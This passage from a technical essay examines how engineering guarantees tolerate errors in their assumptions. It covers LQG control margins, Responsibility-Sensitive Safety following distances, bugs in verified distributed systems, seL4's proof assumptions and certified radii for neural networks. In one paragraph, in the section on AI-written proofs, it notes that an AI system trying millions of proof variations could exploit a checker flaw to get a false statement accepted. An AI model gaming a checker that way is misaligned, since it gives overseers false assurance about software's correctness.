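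The probability distribution would add another assumption that could be wrong to a safety guarantee, and an info-gap analysis can measure how much error in that assumption is tolerable. Suppose the developers of C and D think the true value is equally likely to be anywhere within 4 units of the estimate, and that all failures are equally bad. Expected utility then favours D, and continues to favour it until the spread reaches 5.5 units. The choice therefore remains correct if the developers have underestimated the spread by up to 1.5 units, or 37.5 per cent of their figure.

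## An optimal controller whose stability guarantee tolerates almost no error

Control engineers learned in the 1970s that minimising expected cost can produce a fragile design. They had a procedure that took a model of a machine and returned the controller with the lowest expected cost, along with a proof that the machine would be stable. According to Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, one such controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader fighter aircraft was also disappointing.

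The procedure yields a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, named for its assumptions of a linear model, Gaussian (normally distributed) noise and a quadratic cost, which grows with the square of the deviations and of the control effort. A state estimator, the Kalman filter, combines noisy measurements with the model's predictions to estimate quantities that the sensors don't measure, such as speed when they measure only position. A feedback rule then multiplies the estimates by fixed numbers to produce a command. Engineers can design the estimator and the feedback rule separately, and if the model is exact, the combination is optimal and stable, meaning that deviations die out.

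Stability margins measure how much error such a loop can withstand. The gain margin is how much stronger or weaker the actuator can be than the model assumes, and the phase margin is how much extra lag the loop can tolerate, in degrees of an oscillation. When sensors measure every state, the controller needs no estimator. It is then just a feedback rule, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which has generous margins. By 1976, researchers at MIT had proved that LQR remains stable if the gain halves or rises by any amount, or if the phase shifts by up to 60 degrees. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) still uses this result for an aircraft controller because the result applies at every flight condition in the design.

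It remained unclear whether any such guarantee survived the addition of an estimator. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose entire abstract reads "There are none," gave a counterexample showing that the guarantees are lost.

### Doyle's two-state example

The controller has to hold two quantities, x₁ and x₂, at zero:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w

Without control, x₁ and x₂ both grow exponentially. The command u acts on x₂, which in turn acts on x₁. A random disturbance w of intensity σ affects both equally, and the only sensor measures x₁ with noise of intensity 1. The controller minimises the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q penalises deviations more heavily relative to control effort. The number m is the actuator's true gain divided by its assumed gain. The controller is designed for m = 1, but if a motor delivers 3 per cent more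 force than specified, m is 1.03.

The optimal feedback rule is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where the hats mark estimates and f = 2 + √(4 + q). The Kalman filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the measured x₁ and its predicted value, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Two states and two estimates give the complete system four modes, whose rates of growth or decay are the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial. The system can be stable only if every coefficient is positive. The last one is 1 + (1 − m)df, so stability requires

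m < 1 + 1/(df).

With q = σ = 5, f and d are both 5, so the actuator can be at most 1/25, or 4 per cent, stronger than assumed. The table gives this limit for three settings, along with the largest fall in gain that the full set of stability conditions allows. The last column is for the same feedback rule with both states measured, which is stable whenever mf exceeds 2, so m has no upper limit.

| q and σ | f and d | Tolerated rise in gain | Tolerated fall in gain | Tolerated fall with both states measured |
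|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4% | 8.5% | 60% |
| 60 | 10 | 1% | 7.0% | 80% |
| 9,600 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.97% | 98% |

If U(h) contains every gain within a fraction h of the assumed one, the robustness ĥ for stability is 1/(df), which is a radius of stability in the sense of the previous section. Raising q or σ can make ĥ arbitrarily small. Lowering them helps little, because f and d always exceed 4, which keeps ĥ below 1/16, or 6.25 per cent.

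An engineer who watched the system for only a few seconds could mistakenly conclude that the controller worked. For example, if q = σ = 60, time is in seconds and the actuator is 2 per cent too strong, deviations double about every 16 seconds, whereas without a controller they would double in less than one second.

Doyle chose an unstable system but noted that stable ones can have equally small margins. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that any particular LQG controller tolerates some error, though the amount depends on the system. Doyle showed only that no single margin holds for all LQG controllers, and he concluded that designers have to check each one.

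### Why the proof is correct and the tolerance still vanishes

When m = 1, the filter predicts the effect of each command exactly, so commands do not affect the estimation error. The polynomial then splits into two factors, one for the feedback rule and one for the filter:

(s² + (f − 2)s + 1)(s² + (d − 2)s + 1).

Since f and d exceed 4, all the coefficients are positive and every mode decays. The proof holds for every q and σ, including 9,600.

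When m differs from 1, each command adds an error of (m − 1)u to the filter's prediction of x₂. This error distorts the estimates, and the feedback rule uses them to compute the next command, which adds another error. The loop is stronger when the filter corrects more sharply (a larger d) and the rule reacts more sharply (a larger f). The designer's cost does not penalise this loop, because it is calculated only at m = 1, where the loop does not exist. Minimising that cost can therefore make df as large as 10,000. Larger values of q and σ make this design more sensitive to error, although Doyle observed that engineers had often regarded them as ways to make a design less sensitive.

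The model does include two kinds of uncertainty, random disturbances and sensor noise. But both are independent of the commands, whereas the error from a wrong gain is proportional to them. So a guarantee can allow for large disturbances and still tolerate very little error in the dynamics.

Measuring every state does not fully solve the problem, because the LQR guarantee applies to controllers that act continuously, and digital controllers act at intervals. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every state is measured but the tolerated rise in gain is still less than 2√σ, where σ is now the penalty on control effort. With a penalty of 0.0001, that is less than 2 per cent.

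### Making the margin a design requirement

Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise as well as the real noise, an idea that grew into a method called loop transfer recovery. It matters where the fictitious noise enters. The real disturbance in the example always hits x₁ and x₂ equally, so the optimal filter corrects both estimates equally. An error in the gain doesn't fit this pattern because it affects x₂ first. Fictitious noise at the actuator makes the filter correct its estimate of x₂ more strongly.

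The table below shows the calculated effect for q = σ = 5. Each row uses the same feedback rule with a different filter, and the tolerated error is the largest error that is safe in both directions.

| Intensity of fictitious noise | Tolerated error in gain | Average cost if the gain is exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (optimal filter) | 4% | 750 |
| 8 | 11% | 888 |
| 80 | 24% | 1,511 |
| 440 | 32% | 2,934 |

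The first improvement more than doubles the tolerance and raises the cost by only 18 per cent. Raising the tolerance from 24 to 32 per cent nearly doubles the cost. The filter now reacts to noise that isn't there, so its estimates are worse whenever the model is right.

H-infinity design, which George Zames introduced to control theory in 1981, limits how much the loop can amplify a signal at any frequency. If the loop amplifies a signal by at most γ, and the model error feeds back less than 1/γ of the amplified signal, the signal shrinks on each pass and the system remains stable. A smaller γ therefore guarantees stability under larger model errors.

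MacMillan and McCuller (2026), in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, applied this to a model of a mirror-alignment loop at LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory. The pure LQG controllers had phase margins below 10 degrees, although engineers usually want at least 30. MacMillan and McCuller then looked for the least noisy controller whose amplification stayed below a chosen limit, and reached margins of around 45 degrees. Noise rose with the margin, so the robust designs performed worse than the theoretical optimum. But at the same margin as LIGO's hand-tuned controller, they could cut the detection range lost to this loop's noise by about a factor of ten.

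A machine with several actuators may tolerate a large error in any one of them, yet become unstable when all of them have small errors. Doyle gave an example in 1979. Three years later he introduced the structured singular value, μ, the reciprocal of the smallest simultaneous error that destabilises the system. If μ is 5, with errors expressed as fractions, the system is stable as long as every error is below 20 per cent. Safonov and Fan describe these developments as a shift in control theory's focus from optimality to robustness.

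### The same trade-off as robust satisficing

Robust control usually starts from a required margin and looks for the best performance compatible with it. A designer who knows that the gain can be wrong by up to 10 per cent would choose fictitious noise of 8, which gives the best performance of the rows in the table that meet this requirement. Robust satisficing instead starts from an acceptable level of performance.

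The robustness curves of the optimal filter and the filter with fictitious noise of 80 cross, as those of the two warehouse controllers did. If the average cost must not exceed 1,000, the optimal filter meets the limit for errors up to 3.5 per cent, while the other fails even with an exact gain, so its robustness is zero. If the limit is 2,000, the optimal filter's robustness rises only to 3.9 per cent, because the system becomes unstable at an error of 4 per cent whatever the limit. The other filter's robustness rises to about 20 per cent.

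Both approaches trade some nominal performance for greater tolerance of error. Robust control, like maximin, suits a designer who has a trustworthy bound on the error. LQG design uses neither a margin nor a limit, which is why its tolerance can be so small.

### Margins for learned controllers

Learning the gain from data reduces the error, but a fragile design needs a very accurate estimate. Lee and colleagues proved a lower bound on the extra cost that any learning method with enough data incurs in the worst case near a given system. In their version of Doyle's example, σ is both the sensor noise and the penalty on effort, and the bound is proportional to 1/(Nσ^(3/2)) for N experiments. If σ is 100 times smaller, keeping the bound the same therefore takes 1,000 times as much data, even though the optimal cost hardly changes. If the learner fixes part of the model at a wrong value, more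 data does not remove the resulting extra cost.

Training a neural network directly on Doyle's system has a similar weakness. In *React to Surprises* (2025), some networks trained on 100-second runs appeared to stabilise the system but became unstable when the runs continued longer. Networks whose structure guarantees stability avoided this, but their guarantee requires a good model of the system.

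In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) proved that their neural network can balance a simulated pendulum even if the motor's output differs from the command by up to 25 per cent at every moment. During training, they searched for violations of the stability conditions and used them as new examples. A separate verifier then checked the finished controller. The proof covers a limited region of starting angles and speeds, about ten times as large as the region an older method could certify for this problem.

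The margin again came with a tradeoff, here a smaller certified region. Before training, the region had an area of 6.0, compared with 8.2 in a related test that assumed an exact gain but allowed a bounded disturbance. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the difference to having to prove stability for every gain in the range. Their controller measures both the angle and the speed of the pendulum, so the result does not show that a learned controller could achieve the same margin if it had to estimate one of them, as in Doyle's example.

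## A safe following distance for automated cars

A controller for a submarine or a pendulum depends on a model of one machine, but an automated car on a motorway also depends on the car in front, whose brakes its designers did not build and cannot test. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules, handles this by assuming limits on what other drivers will do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced RSS, which was developed at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems.

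Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage. They thought society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, who have about one fatal accident per million hours. Demonstrating this by road testing would take roughly 30 billion miles, and developers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software.

RSS guarantees that a car that obeys its rules will never cause a crash, but the car can still be in one. If it is in the middle lane with others on all sides, it can do nothing to stop one of them from swerving into it. The guarantee rests on a mathematical version of the duty of care in tort law, under which a careful driver prepares for the reasonable mistakes of others but not for everything they could physically do. If all road users obeyed the rules and kept within the assumed limits, there would be no crashes,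 a result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia".

The rules cover cutting in, right of way and poor visibility, among other things. The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front, and it reduces to a formula simple enough to check by hand.

### The distance formula

Suppose that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules assume it can. The rear car takes some time to respond and, in the worst case, is accelerating during that time. It then brakes at no less than a fixed rate until it stops. The gap is safe if the cars do not touch. Let v₁ and v₂ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the response time, a the rear car's maximum acceleration while it responds, b₁ its minimum braking and b₂ the front car's maximum braking. The smallest safe gap is

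d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car travels before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance.

The proof that a car following this rule never hits the one in front uses induction. As long as the gap is larger than d, no collision is imminent. When the gap falls to d, the rear car must respond as described, and the formula ensures that it either regains a safe gap or stops in time. The same argument applies each time the gap falls to d again, so the planner never has to simulate the distant future. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to prove the rule for cars travelling in a line.

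The original proof also assumes, less obviously, that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, an Intel-funded study of RSS, found that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when the front car starts braking at 4 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 second, then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's final position. But the rear car gains 7.5 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so if the gap were any smaller than that, they would collide while both were still moving. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for such cases.

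### Tolerance at a gap of 120 metres

In this example, the front car has the better brakes. Both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 second, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, the documentation for a software library that implements RSS, adopts these two braking figures as a starting point from a rule of thumb in German driving schools. The rear car travels 31 metres before braking and another 128 metres while braking from 32 m/s. The front car needs 56.25 metres to stop. The minimum gap is 31 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres.

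At exactly this distance, the cars stop bumper to bumper in the worst case, so the robustness is zero. A rear car that stays 120 metres behind has 17.25 metres to spare. The table shows how large an error in the harmful direction this margin covers, first for each quantity alone and then for several that are wrong by the same fraction.

| Quantity in error | Values at which the cars just touch | Tolerated error |
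|---|---|---|
| Rear car's braking | 3.52 m/s² | 12% |
| Response time | 1.36 s | 36% |
| Front car's braking | 11.5 m/s² | 44% |
| Rear car's acceleration while responding | 3.97 m/s² | 99% |
| Both braking rates | 3.64 and 8.72 m/s² | 9% |
| Both braking rates and response time | 3.71 m/s², 8.58 m/s² and 1.07 s | 7% |

If both braking rates and the response time are all wrong by 10 per cent, the rear car needs a gap of 127 metres. With a gap of 120 metres, it hits the front car at about 7 m/s (26 km/h). The first four rows alone could therefore give the false impression that the design can cope with errors of 10 per cent in its assumptions.

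All the errors use up the same margin of 17.25 metres. A 1 per cent error in the rear car's braking uses up about 1.28 metres, the same error in the front car's braking 0.56 metres, and in the response time 0.48 metres. Together they use up 2.32 metres, so the margin covers errors of about 7.4 per cent in all three at once, or slightly less because the distance used up grows faster than in proportion to the error. The tolerance for each quantity in isolation is calculated as if the entire margin were available for that quantity's error, so a list of such figures overstates the tolerance unless only one assumption can be wrong at a time. Adding the acceleration to the joint calculation lowers the result only from 7.2 to 6.7 per cent.

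Giving every quantity the same percentage error is a choice of scale, and its drawbacks are described in the section on objections. Another method is to fix the error in one quantity and calculate how much error the design can tolerate in the others. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², 25 per cent above the assumed maximum, the tolerated shortfall in the rear car's braking drops from 12 per cent to 4.5 per cent.

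Errors can also partly cancel. If rain reduced both cars' braking by the same fraction, both stopping distances would lengthen, and the 120-metre gap would tolerate a loss of 19 per cent. The joint figure of 9 per cent applies when the rear car brakes worse than expected and the front car brakes better. Whether designers need to allow for that combination depends on facts about roads and vehicles that cannot be derived from the formula.

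### Friction, slopes, curves and other vehicles

Koopman and colleagues give reasons to take the combination seriously. Grip depends on the strip of road under each tyre, so in snow the front car may brake hard on a cleared track while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice. The front car may have better tyres, upgraded brakes or a driver with stronger legs. The rear car's brakes may be overheated or wet from a puddle, and its tyres may be cold or worn. Most cars are not designed to brake at more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some probably can, and friction alone does not prevent it. Intel puts the limit for modern cars at 12 m/s².

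If the front car braked at 12 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the error would be 50 per cent, more than the 44 per cent that the 120-metre gap tolerates. The required gap would be 121.5 metres, so the rear car would be only 1.5 metres short and would hit the front car at about 3.5 m/s. From a gap of 102.75 metres, it would hit at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h.

The claim about responsibility would still hold after either crash. Under the definitions in *Vision Zero*, a follow-up paper (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018), a front car that slows down faster than the assumed limit has not responded properly, so the rear car is not to blame. If the rear car's own brakes had been too weak, the claims about responsibility and collisions would both have failed. For passengers, the relevant tolerance is how much error the claim about collisions can withstand.

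Slopes affect the rear car's braking proportionally more than the front car's. On a 6 per cent downgrade, gravity reduces each car's braking by about 0.59 m/s². This is 15 per cent of the rear car's 4 m/s² but only 7 per cent of the front car's 8 m/s², so the minimum gap rises to 120.3 metres, just over the 120 available. On a dry road, the rear car could probably brake harder than 4 m/s² and make up the difference, but not if 4 m/s² was the most its tyres could deliver.

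A car cannot brake as hard in a curve because its tyres must also push it sideways. At 30 m/s, a bend with a radius of 450 metres requires a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s². If the tyres can deliver only 4 m/s² in total, this leaves √(4² − 2²) = 3.46 m/s² for braking, a loss of 13 per cent, which is again slightly more than the rear car can tolerate by itself.

Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for many combinations of braking, assuming a speed of 25 m/s (90 km/h), a response time of half a second and an acceleration of 0.3 g. The table below shows their results for a front car that can brake at up to 1 g, along with the loss of braking relative to the first row.

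| Rear car's minimum braking | Loss of braking | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 g | none | 40.5 m |
| 0.5 g | 17% | 52.4 m |
| 0.4 g | 33% | 70.3 m |
| 0.3 g | 50% | 100.1 m |
| 0.1 g | 83% | 338.2 m |
| 0.05 g | 92% | 695.3 m |

The 120-metre gap was a sixth longer than the minimum of 102.75 metres. Lengthening the 40.5-metre gap by the same proportion would cover a fall in braking of about 10 per cent. The smallest step in the table is 17 per cent, and ice reduces braking by more than 80 per cent. A tolerance of around 10 per cent can cover some wear, a gentle slope or a slightly damp road, but it is far too small for a car that assumes a dry road when the road is icy.

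Other events are hard to express as an error of a particular size. A boulder may fall in front of the leading car and stop it almost at once, or another car may cut in and take most of the gap. Koopman and colleagues also mention a lorry that spilled a load of slime eels. Only the boulder is easy to allow for, because a gap equal to the rear car's full stopping distance, 159 metres in the worked example, would prevent a collision even if the front car stopped instantly. That gap would be safe whatever the error in the front car's assumed braking, but no finite gap can allow for every error in the rear car's braking, since its stopping distance grows without limit as its brakes weaken.

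### The cost of a longer gap

A longer gap means fewer cars on the road. If every car is 5 metres long and drives at a steady 30 m/s, the number that can pass a point in one lane each hour is 108,000 / (gap + 5), with the gap in metres. The next table uses the parameters of the worked example and the tolerance for simultaneous errors in both braking rates and the response time.

| Gap | Joint tolerance | Cars per lane per hour |
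|---|---|---|
| 102.75 m | 0 | 1,002 |
| 120 m | 7% | 864 |
| 140 m | 15% | 745 |
| 200 m | 33% | 527 |

Tolerating errors of a third would therefore reduce the lane's capacity by nearly half. Even the gap with no tolerance is long by ordinary standards. Intel cites a German custom of leaving half the speedometer reading in metres, which is 54 metres at 108 km/h and would let through about 1,830 cars an hour. Intel's documentation also cautions that a car cannot take part in dense traffic if the braking assumed for it differs widely from the braking assumed for the other car. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) observe that operators of automated cars already choose larger gaps and lower speeds because of errors in sensing and control, although one of the hopes for such cars was that they could follow each other more closely.

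Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2017, writing that a very high limit on the front car's braking makes the model sounder but the driving extremely defensive, and that regulators should settle on reasonable values. In *Vision Zero*, they describe the aim as being ready for unexpected but reasonable events and ignoring completely unreasonable ones. Regulators can settle who is responsible by deciding which risks a driver must allow for, but this does not change how hard cars can brake. Intel doubts that it would be possible or tolerable to forbid drivers from using the full power of their brakes.

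Their other reply is that automated cars can respond faster and brake harder than the cautious figures allow. If the response time is half a second and the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², the minimum gap falls from 102.75 to 39 metres. A gap of 51 metres then gives the same 7 per cent joint tolerance as 120 metres did before, and the lane can carry about 1,940 cars an hour. This is a strong reply for dry roads. But braking at 6 m/s² on level ground needs a friction coefficient of about 0.61, compared with 0.41 for 4 m/s², so rain or ice is more likely to make the assumption false. If the tyres could deliver only 4 m/s², this car would need a gap of 79 metres.

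The response time can also increase. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle, where a slow network can delay the response. In the worked example, each extra tenth of a second of response time adds nearly 5 metres to the minimum gap.

*Vision Zero* also proposes a system that helps human drivers by braking gently as soon as the gap becomes unsafe. Existing emergency systems brake hard at the last moment and, in one American study, were associated with 64 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that their system would prevent about 99 per cent of front-to-rear crashes. They assume that hardware, software or sensing fails in no more than one in a hundred dangerous situations, a rate they say would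 be far too high for a driverless car. Gentle braking takes longer to build up, so it needs a longer safe gap and does not recover the lost capacity.

Koopman and colleagues recommend changing the assumptions to match the driving conditions. They divide a car's operating conditions into small regions, such as flat dry road or steep icy road, and prove safety within each one using its own limits. The car can then follow at 40 metres in good conditions and reserve the very long gaps for ice. They keep probability distributions out of the formula because including them would lose much of the benefit of a proof. The car uses probability only to decide which region it is in. For example, it might switch to the limits for patchy ice as it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. Switching limits recovers much of the lost capacity, but choosing the wrong region can leave the gap far too short.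 A car that uses the limits from the 0.6 g row of their results on a road that allows only 0.3 g will follow at 40.5 metres when it needs 100.1. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

### IEEE 2846 and the assumptions it covers

IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers the assumptions behind models such as RSS but does not require any particular model. An overview of the standard (IEEE, 2022) lists common driving scenarios and, for each one, the properties of other road users for which a model must assume a limit. When one car follows another, the property is the maximum braking of the car in front. When a pedestrian crosses the road, the properties include walking speed and response time.

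The overview gives these limits as symbols, so developers still need to find the numbers. The assumptions must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the standard defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. Braking at 12 m/s² is technically possible, so whether a limit of 8 m/s² is acceptable depends on how often drivers exceed it. When IEEE prepared the overview in January 2022, it knew of only two such assumptions in regulation. Germany allowed developers to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems treated any need to brake at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency. With the German figure, the minimum gap in the worked example is 114 metres, so a gap of 120 metres leaves 6 metres for all other errors.

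Recorded traffic is another source of numbers. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) followed the standard's method to extract limits on the behaviour of other road users, and *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* fits the parameters of RSS to everyday driving. Such data are good evidence of what drivers usually do, but weaker evidence of how hard a driver will brake in an emergency, because they include few emergencies.

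The standard (IEEE, 2022) is still active. An amendment, 2846a-2025, adds scenarios and types of road user. Its approved draft was on sale as of May 2026, with the formal version due that summer (IEEE, 2026). IEEE 3321, a companion document published in April 2025, explains how to choose and check values for the assumptions. The working group planned a workshop for July 2026 to consider new projects.

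Stating a limit does not show how much error in it the design can tolerate. The overview includes robustness analysis among the methods developers can use to check a model, but does not define what counts as a pass. The standard's list covers only the behaviour of others, so for car following it also omits the rear car's own braking. In the worked example, the rear car's braking has the smallest tolerance, 12 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the front car's braking.

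Sensing errors are also out of scope, according to IEEE's *WG* page for the working group, but they matter here because the car has to measure the gap. If a measured gap of 120 metres can be wrong by the same fraction as the two braking rates, the response time and the acceleration, the joint tolerance falls from 6.7 to 4.6 per cent.

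## Verified software and neural networks on real machines

The proof that a following distance is safe assumes that the car's computer calculates the distance correctly. Engineers can also prove that the program itself meets its specification, as they have for an operating-system kernel, a compiler and several storage systems. But a verified program still runs on hardware that the proof only partly describes, alongside unverified software. Some of the resulting errors are small numerical differences, which a margin can absorb. Others, such as a lost message or a gap in the specification, are hard to express as a distance from the proof's assumptions.

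### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a search for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, called replicas, which exchange messages according to a set of rules, or protocol, to keep the copies consistent. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement. IronFleet and Verdi make the replicas behave like a single reliable server. Chapar provides a weaker guarantee, causal consistency, under which nobody should see a reply before the message it answers.

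The researchers read the code and the specifications, and ran the systems with a tool that duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and returned spurious errors. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols and found none, but they found 16 elsewhere. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk.

| Location | Bugs | Example of a false assumption | Consequence |
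|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, communication | 5 | The network never duplicates a packet | An old value overwrites a newer one |
| Shim layer, disk | 3 | A write to disk either finishes or never starts | The server crashes whenever it tries to recover |
| Shim layer, resource limits | 3 | A message can be any size | The server stops answering clients |
| Specification | 2 | The specification requires the server to execute each request only once | A faulty server can pass verification |
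| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool notices when the prover crashes | Any program can pass verification |

Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers sent updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A single lost packet could permanently hide an update from some clients. The developers replied that Chapar guarantees causal consistency as long as the network behaves as assumed. The proof does establish this, but the code they shipped did not meet its conditions.

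The specification bug in IronFleet was harder to notice because the server worked correctly. It recognised repeated requests and executed each one only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the check for repeats, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not regard the omission as a bug, since their definition of correct behaviour did not include executing a request exactly once. An application developer who expected exactly-once execution could have relied on a property that nobody had proved.

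IronFleet's tools had a more basic fault that made them accept every program, including programs that asserted a falsehood. The package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed when it started. The build tool missed the crash because it stopped reading the output after a message that reported no errors, and the crash was reported in the next message.

One of Verdi's bugs caused a crash inside code generated from a verified function. The function correctly listed the updates that a replica had missed while offline, but it ran out of memory if there were more than 500,000. The proof covered the contents of the list but not the memory needed to build it.

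Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in a single year of reports for four widely used systems without proofs. They caution against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still good evidence that the proofs worked. Fonseca and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study of 11 compilers, which found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a verified compiler.

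The faulty components typically contained only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the software that each proof relied on, so they are practical to test. The researchers built a toolkit that tests only these components, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three systems, had no bugs in its shim layer.

### What seL4's proofs assume

A developer can test an assumption only after identifying it. The developers of seL4, a microkernel, publish theirs. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. The seL4 proofs establish that its C code matches its specification and, for some processors, that the compiled program does too. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the remaining assumptions are these:

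| Assumption | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|
| Handwritten assembly code is correct | About 340 lines for ARM processors and a similar number for others |
| The kernel starts in a correct initial state | About 1,200 lines of boot code |
| The hardware meets its specification | Tampering, faults and use outside its operating conditions |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | Effects of stale or misplaced data in the caches |
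| Other devices do not overwrite the kernel | Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor |
| The model includes every route by which secrets can leak | Known timing channels |
| The logic is consistent and the prover has checked the proof correctly | Errors in the foundations of mathematics or in the proof checker |

According to the list, an ordinary device driver cannot break the kernel's security, but the driver of a device that writes directly to memory can, so the system's builder has to verify that driver as well. The developers say the assumption about leaks is false, but only the proof of confidentiality depends on it.

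The seL4 developers also point out where their evidence is weaker. The proof that the kernel uses virtual memory safely depends on a set of conditions that people wrote by hand. The proof checker cannot detect a missing condition, so the developers ask readers to trust that the set is complete. Other claims depend on the configuration, because the developers have not proved every property for every processor. The proofs also assume that the compiler is correct, except on processors for which a separate tool has checked its output, and then only with the right settings.

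This list of assumptions is more useful than the statement that seL4 is "formally verified". An engineer who wants to use seL4 in a vehicle can go through the list and ask whether the vehicle's network card writes directly to memory, or whether the processor will get too hot. The list does not include how likely each assumption is to fail, but the developers say that problems are much more likely to come from the hardware and the unverified code than from the logic or the prover.

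### Proofs and specifications written by AI

Until recently, few developers could afford proofs like these. In October 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reported that Anthropic and the company Theorem had used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 software libraries. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. They still depend on a model of the processor and of how Linux runs a program, as *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out.

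The infrastructure on which AI runs is also a target for verification. In 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving surveyed formal-methods experts on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure it, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one attempt, Keystone, which ARIA funds as part of its move towards verified software. Keystone aims to build software for serving language models, with machine-checked proofs. Such software often handles queries from several customers on the same graphics processor, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another.

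ARIA argued in its call for these projects that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This holds for proofs, because a checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. But people still have to audit the specifications, as Ammann acknowledges.

Evidence on how well AI writes specifications is mixed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning, so verification based on them may give false assurance. *Specula* (2026) reports that a fully autonomous system can write reliable specifications for existing system code, even though the AI agents inside it are often unreliable. The two findings may be compatible, because an agent can compare its specification with existing code, whereas often only the person who described what they wanted in English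 can say whether the translation is right.

AI also makes an error in the proof checker more serious. A person writing a proof by hand is unlikely to stumble on a flaw that makes the checker accept a false statement, but an AI system that tries millions of variations until the checker accepts one might. Keles notes that people now raise this possibility when discussing new proofs in Lean, a widely used proof checker. He estimates that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, so reviewers can no longer examine each project as closely as they examined seL4. He wants developers to stop calling software verified and instead state which properties they have proved and what the proof relies on.

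### The certified radius of a neural network

A neural network that classifies images has no specification comparable to a kernel's, because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign. Researchers usually verify the narrower property that small changes to a given image do not change the network's answer. Let pixel brightness range from 0 to 1, and let U(h) contain every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than h. These sets form an info-gap model centred on the original image. The robustness ĥ is the largest h at which every image in the set still gets the same answer. A certified radius is a lower bound on ĥ that a verifier has proved.

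For a network with one layer and two classes, ĥ is simple to calculate. The network gives each class a score, and the winning class's lead is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. If every pixel can change by up to h, the lead can fall by at most h times the sum of the weights' absolute values. As with the warehouse robots, ĥ is the margin (here, the lead) divided by the sensitivity (here, that sum). With a lead of 2.4 and a sum of 20, ĥ is 2.4/20 = 0.12.

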